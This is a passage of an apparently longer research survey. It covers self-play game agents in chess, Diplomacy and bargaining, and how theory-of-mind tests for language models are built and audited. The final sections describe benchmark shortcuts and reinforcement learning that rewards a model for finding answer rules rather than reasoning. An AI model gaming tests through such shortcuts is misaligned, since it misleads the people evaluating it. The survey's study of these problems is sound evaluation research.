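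The reason the new network helped is less clear. Marcogio9 (2024) explains in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* that the developers trained it further on knight-odds games between Leela and an engine that emulated strong human play. The network then played the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 14 wins, 2 losses and 2 draws. It may have learned where strong human players tend to go wrong. But it had also practised playing without a knight, which the original network had little reason to learn, and the developers were also trying to improve its openings. Separating these explanations would require another network, trained on the same positions against a weakened engine that did not play like a person. The Overcooked experiments lacked a similar control.

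Leela's play against weaker players suggests that it doesn't adapt much to the person it is playing. In a tournament in Jerusalem with long time limits, it played 31 games at rook odds against people rated from 1900 to 2463, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5. Its developers say that it plays as though any opponent were strong enough to score 50%, so it often allows an early draw by repetition when the opening goes badly. Weaker players take the draw, whereas a program that accounted for their weakness would have played on.

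The blitz results also depend a lot on the time control. Leela's rook-odds performance was about 600 rating points lower in Jerusalem than in blitz against the top grandmasters. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes a report that Benjamin was leading Leela 4–3 with one slow game to play. People also learn how to play against the engine. In 2026 the developers offered a prize to the first titled player to outscore Leela in games where it gave up its queen for a knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports that only Jeffery Xiong succeeded, by 20 points to 14, and that he credited his earlier practice against Leela's queen-odds version.

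### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who holds 18 of them wins. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can support another player's attack only if the support order exactly matches the move that player ordered. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages, so they have to guess who will help them and how.

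In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without any human data. On each turn of a self-play game, one network proposed orders for every player and another estimated the value of the resulting positions. The program used these proposals and estimates to calculate an approximate equilibrium for that turn, then trained both networks on the result. It also tried small changes to the proposed orders to find good ones that the first network had missed.

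The researchers first tested the method on a two-player version, France against Austria, which keeps the vast number of possible orders but removes the need for allies. Leading players of this version could practise against DORA as much as they liked before playing 26 games that counted. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. Its overall score was 87%, or 78% after an adjustment to reduce the effect of luck.

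DORA was still far from equilibrium play. A program trained specifically to beat it won between 86% and 91% of games, depending on how DORA searched. The human players had not found the same weaknesses. Even in a zero-sum game, a superhuman record against people doesn't mean that an agent has found a safe strategy.

For the seven-player game, the researchers trained a new DORA agent and had it play against agents built from human data. One was DipNet, which Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained on more than 150,000 human games (*No Press Diplomacy*, 2019). SearchBot, which is stronger, adds a one-turn search to networks trained on human games. If all seven players were equally good, each would score 14.3%.

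| Single agent | Six copies of | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored well above an equal share among the DipNets, so its skill still helped. But it did worse with agents from a separate run of its own training than with either of the human-like agents. It had trouble with unfamiliar agents in general, as did the self-play agents in Kang and colleagues' grid game.

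Bakhtin and colleagues trace this to players' need to match their orders. If two players want to attack a third, one has to attack and the other has to support. Either arrangement can become the convention, and an agent that expects the wrong one gets no help. Self-play has also produced superhuman agents for six-player poker, where players need one another's help much less, so having more than two players isn't enough to cause the problem.

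### A penalty for departing from human play

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept self-play close to human conventions by subtracting a penalty from each player's payoff. Let $\pi_i$ be the probabilities with which player $i$ chooses its possible orders, $\pi_{-i}$ those of the other players, and $\tau_i$ the probabilities given by a network that imitates people. Each player then maximises

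$$\tilde u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i)$$

where

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i)=\sum_a \pi_i(a)\log\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)}$$

The last quantity is zero when the player chooses exactly as the imitating network would, and grows as the player favours orders that people rarely give. The number $\lambda_i$ sets the strength of the penalty for doing so.

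Suppose people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10%, but B would earn 0.1 more on a scale where winning the game is worth 1. With the other players' behaviour held fixed, the best policy under the penalty gives each order a probability proportional to $\tau_i(a)\,e^{u_i(a)/\lambda_i}$. The player then chooses B 23% of the time when $\lambda_i$ is 0.1 and more than 99.9% of the time when it is 0.01. The higher $\lambda_i$ is, the closer play stays to human habits when another order has a modest advantage.

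The agent, Diplodocus, uses both kinds of $\lambda$ value. To calculate what the other players might do, it draws their $\lambda$ at random from a range, which allows for players who follow human habits to different degrees. It then chooses its own orders with a very low $\lambda$. In the chain from history to payoff, it forecasts from human play and then comes close to a best response.

The researchers entered four agents in an online tournament with 62 people. Each of the 200 games had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. Two of the agents were versions of Diplodocus, one trained with a higher range of penalties and the other with a lower range. The third, BRBot, was trained like the human-aware agent in Overcooked, to do as well as possible against players that only imitated people. The fourth was DORA. The ranks below are among the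 43 participants, human and artificial, who played at least five games.

| Agent | Average score (± one standard error) | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

DORA got roughly an equal share of the points, so the method that had beaten top players in the two-player game produced an average player against six people. The gap between DORA and Diplodocus-High is nearly three standard errors. The other gaps are less certain, and Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the tournament doesn't establish that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best people. The contractor who ran the tournament ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. In their separate tests among artificial agents, Diplodocus led BRBot more clearly, by 28% or 29% to 18%.

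These results are in slight tension with those of fictitious co-play, which produced good Overcooked partners by training them with varied artificial agents and no human data. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge such methods but note that nobody had shown them to be competitive with people in large collaborative games. A varied enough set of agents may cover most of what a partner might do in a small kitchen, but Diplomacy has far too many possible conventions for that approach.

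### Starting from random weights and starting from human data

In both chess and Diplomacy, self-play can produce very strong agents that don't predict people well. Leela could beat people at ordinary chess without good predictions of their moves. Prediction mattered more for DORA in seven-player Diplomacy, because its results depended on people whose conventions it had never encountered. Both agents started from random weights, so neither began with a model of human play.

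Language models can inherit a model of people that extends to chess. On the positions that Monroe and colleagues used to test Maia-3, the general-purpose language model GPT-3.5 matched 53.7% of human moves. That is more than the original Maia or Maia-2, which were both built to predict human moves, although GPT-3.5 had the advantage of seeing the earlier moves of each game. Leela's poor forecasts are therefore weak evidence of how well a language model would predict people after a period of self-play.

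In a closer comparison, Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) started one of their agents, DNVI, from networks trained on human games, then had it learn by self-play without any penalty for departing from human play. They tested its predictions on roughly 630 human games held out of the imitation training. DNVI's moves diverged from people's as self-play went on, while Diplodocus-High continued to predict human moves accurately as its own play improved. Initial training on human games was evidently not enough to keep an agent's predictions human-like throughout self-play.

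It is unclear whether a language model would lose its knowledge of people in the same way. DNVI used one network to propose its own orders and everyone else's, so changing how it played also changed what it predicted. A language model can answer a question about what a person would do separately from choosing its own move, so self-play might alter its moves while leaving those answers largely intact.

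## A language model bargains with people after self-play

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had people bargain with the language model GPT-3.5 before and after it practised with copies of itself. A held-out human test of a language model needs this comparison. The result is early, and GPT-3.5 was already well behind GPT-4 at the time. It also had so much trouble following the rules of the game that its later scores are easy to misread.

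### One game with three objectives

The game comes from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017). The researchers also had agents practise with each other, but alternated this with further training on human dialogues to keep their English recognisable. These agents negotiated better with people than agents that had only imitated the dialogues.

Two players divide a set of five to seven items, made up of books, hats and balls. Each player knows its own values for the items but not the other player's. The players exchange messages until one of them submits a private proposal listing the items it wants, and the other must then submit one too. If the two proposals add up to exactly the items available, each player scores the value of its share. Otherwise both score zero. Each player can score at most 10, and no division gives both of them 10.

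Liao and colleagues varied how much the players' interests conflict. If a player's own share is worth $X$ to it, and the other player's share is worth $Y$ to the other player, its reward is

$$R=X+\lambda Y$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the original game, which is semi-competitive because the players want different things but both lose out if they can't agree. Setting it to 1 makes the game cooperative, and −1 makes it strictly competitive.

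For example, suppose Ann and Ben are dividing three books, two hats and a ball. Ann values a book at 1 point, a hat at 3 and the ball at 1, and Ben values them at 2, 1 and 2. If Ann takes the hats and the ball, her share is worth 7 and Ben's three books are worth 6. In the semi-competitive game, they earn 7 and 6. In the cooperative game, they each earn 13, and could have earned 14 by giving Ben the ball. In the strictly competitive game, Ann earns 1 and Ben loses 1, so Ben should have refused the deal.

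### Ten rounds of practice

In each round of training, two copies of the model played 500 games. This produced 1,000 dialogues, two per game, one from each player's side. The researchers kept only the dialogues with above-average reward and fine-tuned the model to reproduce them. They repeated this with each new model for up to ten rounds. The prompt explained the rules but contained no example dialogues, and the main training runs used no human games.

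A model can learn this way only if it sometimes succeeds. Two open-weight models, Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B, scored above zero too rarely to improve. GPT-3.5 succeeded just often enough to learn, reaching a valid agreement with its copy in 6.8% of games. It often invented items or lost track of what its own items were worth.

GPT-3.5 began with an average of 0.4 points in the semi-competitive game, and scores are whole numbers, so any dialogue that earned a single point was above average. In the first rounds, the filter therefore selected for agreements of almost any kind. Later, when most games ended in agreement, a dialogue needed a better-than-average deal to pass, and the training began to favour whichever side had scored higher. If the model learned to bargain through self-play, it probably did so in these later rounds.

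### Scores with people

The researchers invited 60 screened workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to play the semi-competitive and cooperative games, and collected 1,175 dialogues between workers and models. Workers earned 20 cents per point in the semi-competitive game and 10 cents in the cooperative game, where scores are about twice as high. Each worker could play up to 40 games. To save money, the researchers tested the model with people only after every other round of training.

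| Game and partner | Score before | Score after self-play | Agreement before | Agreement after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive, own copy | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.8% | 96.4% |
| Semi-competitive, people | 0.8 | 4.9 | 13.3% | 76.5% |
| Cooperative, own copy | 0.7 | 12.1 | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Cooperative, people | 4.6 | 11.6 at its peak, 8.7 after ten rounds | 32.7% | 64.0% |

Self-play improved the model's results with people. Before training, the model did far better with people than with a copy of itself in the cooperative game, because people steered it away from mistakes, for instance by suggesting which items to propose. People similarly learned to work around the self-play agent in Overcooked. People had less reason to help in the semi-competitive game, where the untrained model scored only 0.8.

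The cooperative score with people peaked at 11.6 and then declined, possibly because the model's cooperative dialogues kept getting longer. Messages between copies of the model often listed the exact value of every item to the sender. A copy can process a long message easily, but Liao and colleagues noticed that people sometimes didn't read such messages in full and then submitted proposals that didn't match.

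### Points per agreement

A failed negotiation scores zero, so the average score is the agreement rate multiplied by the average number of points per agreement. Dividing the score by the rate shows whether the model struck better deals or just more of them. For the semi-competitive games with people, the results are

$$\frac{0.8}{0.133}\approx 6.0\ \text{ before},\qquad \frac{4.9}{0.765}\approx 6.4\ \text{ after}$$

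If the model had kept earning 6.0 points per agreement and only its agreement rate had changed, its score would have risen to 4.6. The change in agreement rate therefore accounts for 3.8 of the 4.1 points it gained.

The calculation works only if the score and the agreement rate come from the same round, and the agreement rates are from the tenth. Liao and colleagues report the 4.9 alongside the cooperative score of 8.7, which is from the end of training, so the 4.9 is almost certainly from the tenth round too. Dividing the peak cooperative score of 11.6 by the tenth-round agreement rate would give a misleading 18.1 points per agreement, when perfect play would average only 15. The correct score of 8.7 gives 13.6, slightly below the 14.1 from before training.

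The starting figure of 6.0 points per agreement is imprecise. The 1,175 dialogues cover at least a dozen versions of the model, so each version played an average of at most about 100 games. At an agreement rate of 13.3%, the untrained model would have made around a dozen deals. One of the paper's tables also gives the untrained model's score as 0.7 instead of 0.8, which would lower the figure to 5.3. Even then, the higher agreement rate would account for about four-fifths of the gain.

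Liao and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the number of training rounds and the model's score. In games with people, it was 0.29 overall but −0.04 among games that ended in agreement. In games with the model's own copies, the correlation among agreements was 0.34. So the model learned to get more out of deals with its copies, but not out of deals with people.

A deal is Pareto-optimal if neither player could gain without the other losing. In semi-competitive games with people, the share of all games that ended in such a deal rose from 8.9% to 49.0%, but the share of agreements that were Pareto-optimal fell from 67% to 64%.

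The simplest explanation for most of the rise in agreement is that the model made fewer formatting errors and fewer statements that contradicted the facts of the game during self-play. Liao and colleagues attribute the gain almost entirely to the model completing more games, and they saw no sign of better negotiating tactics. The higher agreement rate could still reflect some skill with people, such as knowing when a reluctant partner is about to walk away. The untrained model may also have reached agreement only in the easiest games, in which case holding steady at 6 points across many harder ones would be an achievement.

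Their comparison with ordinary fine-tuning also suggests that the untrained model mainly needed to learn how to play, since a few hundred examples of competent play did nearly as much as self-play. After they trained GPT-3.5 on 300 successful human games from the 2017 dataset, it scored 4.8 with people, about the same as after ten rounds of self-play. Training on GPT-4's games with itself instead gave 4.2, and 11.0 in the cooperative version.

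Some of these fine-tuned models improved further through self-play. After two rounds, the score with people of the model trained on human games rose from 4.8 to 5.7. This gain is smaller but more interesting, because the model could already play. We would need its agreement rates to know whether it was making better deals. The results are also unstable. The semi-competitive model that started from GPT-4's games rose from 4.2 to 5.8 in two rounds, then fell to 3.6 in the third.

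The experiment shows that self-play doesn't always make a language model harder for people to bargain with. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for private conventions to dominate, or that better language models are less prone to them. They also suggest that a language model playing itself may resemble a varied population of partners, because it learned from text by many people. That would make its self-play more like fictitious co-play in Overcooked. The experiment didn't test any of these explanations.

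### The missing test of strict competition

The strictly competitive game would give the best evidence of whether self-play had taught the model to beat people. In this game a player can guarantee at least 0 by claiming every item. Either the other player claims nothing and loses, or the proposals clash and both get 0. The model can therefore score above 0 only if a person accepts a deal worth more to the model than to them. As with chess at odds, a good score would suggest that the model was exploiting its opponents' mistakes.

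Liao and colleagues never ran a full human test of this version because the training failed. Positive scores were scarce, so they also kept dialogues that ended in a valid agreement with a score of zero. The copies agreed more and more often, but each listed the items the other player should receive instead of its own. Their proposals still matched because both copies did this. With a person who has agreed to take the books, however, both the person and the model will ask for the books, so their proposals will conflict.

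The researchers had each round's model play 100 games against GPT-4 and found no improvement. About 95% of pilot games with people ended without agreement. Refusing a deal is often the right move in this version, so a low agreement rate isn't necessarily a bad result. But the swapped proposals show that the model had learned a habit that worked only with itself, rather than learning to refuse bad deals.

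This is surprising because theory supports self-play most strongly in two-player zero-sum games. Liao and colleagues attribute it to a shortage of successful dialogues, which let a few odd ones dominate the training. We can therefore infer little from their result about what a more capable model would learn from strict competition, especially one that could follow the rules from the start.

### How recent papers evaluate models after game training

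More recent projects have trained language models on games the models could already play or learned to play well. Three papers from 2025 and 2026 show how researchers test the results, though they are too few to represent the field.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained several models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny form of poker) and a simple negotiation game. Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, used six games, including Connect Four and liar's dice. They estimated the value of each move from how often the player who made it went on to win, then trained the model to prefer the better moves. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, combined mathematics problems with three kinds of game. The opponent was always another model, Qwen3-14B, so this isn't self-play, but it raises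 the same question about what carries over from training.

| Study | Opponent in training | Opponents in the main tests | Tests outside games | Games with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Own copies | Own copies, GPT-4, people | None | 1,175 |
| Liu and colleagues | Own copies | Gemini-2.0-Flash, models trained on single games | Eight benchmarks, mostly mathematics | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Own copies | A random player, a search program, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | General knowledge | None |
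| Lyu and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Mathematics, general knowledge, writing, social reasoning | None |

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their opponents were all scripted programs or language models, and leave human opponents for future work. The other two projects had less reason to include people, since they use games mainly to improve general abilities. Liu and colleagues, for instance, mostly wanted to know whether self-play improves mathematical reasoning, and found that it raised one small model's average on their eight benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%.

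The weakness of the starting model still affects how to interpret the gains in their game results. Averaged over six games, the model won 18.7% of its games against Gemini-2.0-Flash before training and 59.5% after self-play. At tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, the untrained model had done worse than a program that moved at random. An instruction-tuned model without self-play training averaged 57.6% across the six games. In the negotiation game, which most resembles dealing with a person, the instruction-tuned model won 46.2% and the self-play model only 33.2%.

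Some of what the model learned concerned its opponents. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for recurring kinds of reasoning in the model's games. One was pattern recognition. In their poker example, the model's output mentions that its opponent has won twice with a king and raises the question of whether that player often bluffs. This is a simple model of the opponent. The researchers then checked whether pattern recognition also appeared in the model's solutions to mathematics problems, where the patterns are in numbers. They didn't test whether pattern recognition would have helped the model predict a person's bluffs.

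Results against one artificial opponent are also a poor guide to results against another. After self-play, Zhang and colleagues' model won 54.8% of its games against GPT-4, counting ties as half a win. It scored only 10.6% against a program that searches ahead, with no wins or ties in Connect Four. At Kuhn poker it scored 45% against GPT-4 but only 35% against a player choosing at random. These figures make it hard to guess how the model would do against people, who make different mistakes from all of these opponents.

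Liu and colleagues trained a model against a fixed opponent instead of copies of itself. Its win rate against that opponent rose from zero to 62.5%, but it gained less on other tests, and they conclude that it was exploiting the opponent's habits. Lyu and colleagues also trained against a fixed model but tested against a different one, which guards against mistaking such exploitation for broader improvement.

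Lyu and colleagues come closest to testing a model's knowledge of people, though they use written questions. One of their training games, Who's the Spy, is a social deduction game in which players describe a secret word and then vote on who has a different one. If practice at this game taught a model something about people, we might expect the model to score higher on SocialIQA, a multiple-choice test of reasoning about everyday social situations.

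The table gives the SocialIQA scores of two sizes of model, each trained on a single task.

| Training | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 75.4% |
| Mathematics | 65.9% | 75.9% |
| Matrix games | 64.1% | 76.2% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 64.1% | 76.4% |
| Who's the Spy | 60.7% | 74.9% |

The smaller model improved greatly, most after training on mathematics and least after training on the social game. Each question has three possible answers, and the model originally scored below chance, so much of its gain probably came from learning to give a usable answer. The larger model, which could already answer the questions, barely changed, and its score fell slightly after training on Who's the Spy.

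## Theory-of-mind scores that change when the story changes

The best-known written test of theory of mind is much older than language models. Psychologists have used the false-belief task with children since 1983, and Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, describe its most familiar version. Sally hides her marble in a basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The examiner then asks three questions:

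- Where will Sally look for her marble? (In the basket.)
- Where is the marble now? (In the box.)
- Where was the marble at first? (In the basket.)

The questions about the marble check that the child has followed the story. The question about where Sally will look tests theory of mind. A child who doesn't consider that Sally didn't see Anne move the marble will say that she'll look in the box. Sally's belief has to be false, because if Anne had left the marble alone, the child could answer correctly just by saying where it was.

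Psychologists call this an unexpected-transfer story. In an unexpected-contents story, a container's contents don't match its label, and the child has to say what a newcomer will think is inside.

### Kosinski's claim

In 2023 Michal Kosinski gave stories of both types to several language models. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, but she reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave "popcorn" a 100% probability of completing a sentence about what Sam sees when she opens the bag, and "chocolate" a 99% probability of completing one about what she believes is inside.

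*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) reports that Kosinski concluded the best models did about as well as nine-year-olds. Kosinski's 2024 paper was more modest, finding that GPT-4 solved about as many of the paper's 40 tasks as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote these tasks from scratch, so that models could not have memorised them.

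Kosinski suggested that theory of mind had emerged as a by-product of training. It would then be part of the model of people that a language model inherits and brings to any later practice with artificial opponents. He also argued that we should either accept the standard tests as valid and conclude that language models have theory of mind, or reconsider what the tests measure in people.

### Ullman's eight alterations

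Ullman replied by making small changes, or perturbations, to the stories. Renaming Sam shouldn't change the answer, so a different answer would show that the model is sensitive to something irrelevant. Making the bag transparent should change it, and a model that still gave the original answer would have missed something relevant.

All eight of Ullman's alterations should change the correct answer. Four alter the popcorn story, and four alter a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work, and John comes back. GPT-3.5 completed two sentences for each version. The first was about what the character believes. In the popcorn story, the second was about what Sam loves eating, given that she is delighted to have found the bag. In the cat story, it was about where the character will look for the cat. The table shows the probability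 GPT-3.5 gave to the answer that was correct before the change.

| Change to the story | Answer after the change | Old answer: belief | Old answer: food or search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% | 36% |
| Sam can't read | Not chocolate | 98% | 78% |
| A friend Sam believes has told her that the bag holds popcorn | Popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% | 63% |
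| The cat's containers are transparent | Box | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | Box | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | Box | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Box | 99% | 54% |

The old answer remained the most likely in every case except one, the question about what Sam loves eating when the bag is transparent. Ullman originally reported a failure there too, but he had accidentally typed two spaces before one sentence. The extra space, which should not have affected the answer, raised the probability of "chocolate" from 36% to 53%.

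The question about Mark is the most informative because it barely changes the story. Mark put the cat in the box himself. Ullman suggests that a model might make this mistake if it had learned a pattern from many Sally–Anne stories, in which someone looks for an object where it no longer is.

Some of the altered stories are less clear than they look in the table. If Sam can't read or see into the bag, she has no reason to believe either answer, but the model still had to complete the sentence. Ullman also kept a line saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. A reader might infer from this that John is still mistaken, and the line seems to conflict with Mark's phone call. But the model still made errors with the transparent containers when Ullman added that John looks carefully around the room.

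### Whether one failure should outweigh many successes

Ullman argues by analogy that eight failures shouldn't be dismissed as outliers among many successes. Suppose a machine gets 100 simple multiplications right, such as 3 × 7, but fails completely at 213 × 261. We would suspect that it had memorised the easy answers, rather than credit it with 99% success at multiplication. A general method would also work for larger numbers.

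He adds that people readily see minds where there are none, so we should start by strongly presuming that a model lacks theory of mind. He thinks we could still presume this even if a later model passed every variation. People judge a mind partly by what produces its behaviour, which is why we can ignore a recording that wishes us a nice day. So a test could be valid for children and still be poor evidence about a machine.

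The best objection is that an altered story may require additional steps, and the model may fail at one of those rather than at reasoning about beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, associate this argument with several papers, including *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), which Ullman co-wrote. Ullman had acknowledged in 2023 that the errors with the cat on the containers might come from misunderstanding the scene. Pi and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Strachan and colleagues in which people did relatively poorly on the transparent-container story, though we wouldn't conclude from this that those people lacked theory of mind.

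Ullman's sample may also be too small. A reply quoted in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that he altered only two of the 40 tasks.

Ullman's argument works well against the claim that GPT-3.5 had a general and reliable theory-of-mind ability, since one clear counterexample refutes it. The argument doesn't identify what the model lacked, but the failure matters for predicting people whatever its cause, because a model that misreads the scene will make a wrong forecast.

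### Shortcuts across six tasks

Shapira and colleagues extended the test to 15 models and six tasks. Their title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to hints from his owner. Models nearly solved some tasks, with one scoring 96% on questions about the social behaviour of moving shapes. In another task, models had to recognise when a character had made a tactless remark and answer further questions about it. GPT-4 got every question right for 27% of the stories, less than the 30% it would have scored by always giving the most common answers.

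The researchers also applied Ullman's changes to Kosinski's stories wherever possible. GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original transfer stories and 83.3% when a trusted person had told the character about the move. It scored zero when the containers were transparent or the objects were on top of them.

An older model, text-davinci-002, had scored 66.7% with the transparent containers and 71.4% with objects on top. Newer models did better on the standard stories but worse on some of the altered ones. Shapira and colleagues suggest that this may be a side effect of training models to be helpful, which could lead them to assume that every detail in a prompt matters, even a label nobody can read. The training text may also play a part, because people seldom write that someone looked for something in the right place and found it, so the surprising ending may be more likely there.

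All of Kosinski's 2023 stories involved false beliefs, so a model that always predicted a false belief would have scored perfectly. Such a test needs matching stories in which the character's belief is true. On a separate set of transfer stories with questions about both true and false beliefs, GPT-3.5 scored 70% overall but only 46% on the false beliefs, which is close to guessing.

Models may also have seen the tests before, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI doesn't publish the training data of its GPT models, so Shapira and colleagues could not tell how much of the models' success came from exposure to the classic stories. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote 2,860 new questions for *ToMBench* to avoid this problem. GPT-4 averaged 75.3% over eight tasks and people averaged 85.4%, but GPT-4 scored higher than people on false beliefs. The researchers attribute that higher score to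 the many false-belief stories already in circulation and to their rigid template, which makes even a new story easy to recognise. Ullman declined to publish a program for generating variations because developers could train a model on its output. In a footnote, he apologised that his own paper might have the same effect.

### Where GPT-4 went wrong with the transparent container

Pi and colleagues took one alteration apart to find the step at which models fail. In their example, a transparent container in a freezer holds ice cream, but its label says "jam". Anna reads the label and is delighted to have found the container. The model has to say which of the two she loves eating. To answer "ice cream", it has to work through a series of inferences:

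transparent container → Anna looks at it → she recognises the ice cream → she believes it holds ice cream → she loves ice cream

The researchers added a few words to the story to supply one step of the reasoning at a time. If the score rose, the model had probably been missing that step. They used 14 scenarios and ran each version 20 times, swapping the contents and the label to cancel any association between a food and its container. Guessing would score 50%. They tested GPT-3.5 on fewer versions because OpenAI withdrew it before they finished.

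| What the story states | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| It is "see-through" instead of "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| Anna looks carefully at it, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | Not tested | 27% |
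| She looks and visualises what is inside | Not tested | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

Replacing "transparent" with "see-through" should not change the answer, and it made no significant difference. Stating that anyone can see inside didn't help either, so the models' errors probably didn't come from misunderstanding the word. Stating that Anna looks at the container helped somewhat, but GPT-4 did well only when the story stated that she recognises the contents. The version in which she recognises the label is almost identical in length and wording, so the extra sentence can't explain the improvement by itself.

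Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise what is in it. They take this as evidence against pure pattern matching, since their versions were no closer to the standard stories than Ullman's were. But they also say this inference is arguably a crucial part of theory of mind, so the error can't be clearly classed as a failure to understand the scene or a failure to reason about beliefs.

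The 90% in the last row is also weaker evidence of belief reasoning than it appears. Telling a model that Anna recognises the ice cream comes close to telling it what she believes. The model then only has to infer that someone delighted to find ice cream probably loves eating it. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could use a belief it had been given, which is easier than working out the belief from what a person can see.

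### How models from 2025 do on altered stories

These results are for models that are now several generations old. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested more recent ones in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. Most were reasoning models, trained to write out a chain of thought before answering. Ullman's stories might have been in the training data, so the researchers wrote new ones, two for each of seven alterations. They left out the question about the person who moved the object. They gave a full point for a correct answer with correct reasoning, and half a point for an answer that was partly correct or that the model corrected late.

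| Model | Altered contents stories (out of 8) | Transfer: a trusted person tells the character (out of 2) | Transfer: the object is in plain view (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 6.5 | 2 | 1 |

The earlier failures on stories with labels and trusted testimony had mostly disappeared, but models still failed when objects were in plain view. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the plain-view stories are simple only for someone who can picture the scene. This fits what Pi and colleagues found in GPT-4, although recent models mostly answer the transparent-bag story correctly.

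The best evidence about reasoning comes from comparing Claude with and without it, because the model is otherwise the same. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes "nike shoes" on it. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box held shoes, but it corrected itself when the researchers asked why. They infer that reasoning makes a model more reliable at finding an answer it could already reach, and doubt that it adds a new form of theory of mind.

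With only 14 stories, a difference of one or two points between models means little. Stronger models have also appeared since these were released in 2025, so even the plain-view failures may be out of date. The improvement is clearer on standard false-belief questions. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models stated how likely a character was to look in each of two coloured containers. GPT-5 consistently gave about 100% to the container that matched the character's belief, whereas GPT-4o was often influenced by where the object really was.

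### Harder tests with shortcuts of their own

As models mastered the classic stories, researchers built harder ones. FANToM uses conversations that characters join and leave, so a model has to keep track of who heard what. ExploreToM searches automatically for complicated stories that models get wrong. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, GPT-4o scored only slightly above chance on these stories.

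A test can be hard for an untrained model and still have a shortcut that training will find. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, checked eight theory-of-mind datasets for this. They had a language model look at some of the questions and propose simple rules for answering them, then tested each rule on other questions. Let $A(h)$ be the share of questions that rule $h$ answers correctly, and $A_0$ the score from guessing or from always giving the most common answer, whichever is higher. They counted a rule as a plausible shortcut if

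$$A(h)-A_0\ge 0.2$$

and the difference was statistically significant. They also checked whether superficial features, such as the length of an answer, gave away which answer was correct.

Four of the eight datasets failed the audit, including FANToM and ExploreToM. The clearest case was Hi-ToM, which asks about nested beliefs, such as where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. One can ignore Emma and Jack and say where the beans were when Nathan left. This rule gets 95% of the answers right, and 99% for the most deeply nested questions. Zhong and colleagues found that questions about where objects are were especially prone to shortcuts, and questions about intentions much less so.

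### Reinforcement learning on theory-of-mind questions

Shortcuts matter more when developers use a test for training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program rewards it if the answer matches the key. This has worked well for mathematics, but with theory-of-mind questions, a model gets the same reward whether it has reasoned about a character or found a rule about where the beans were.

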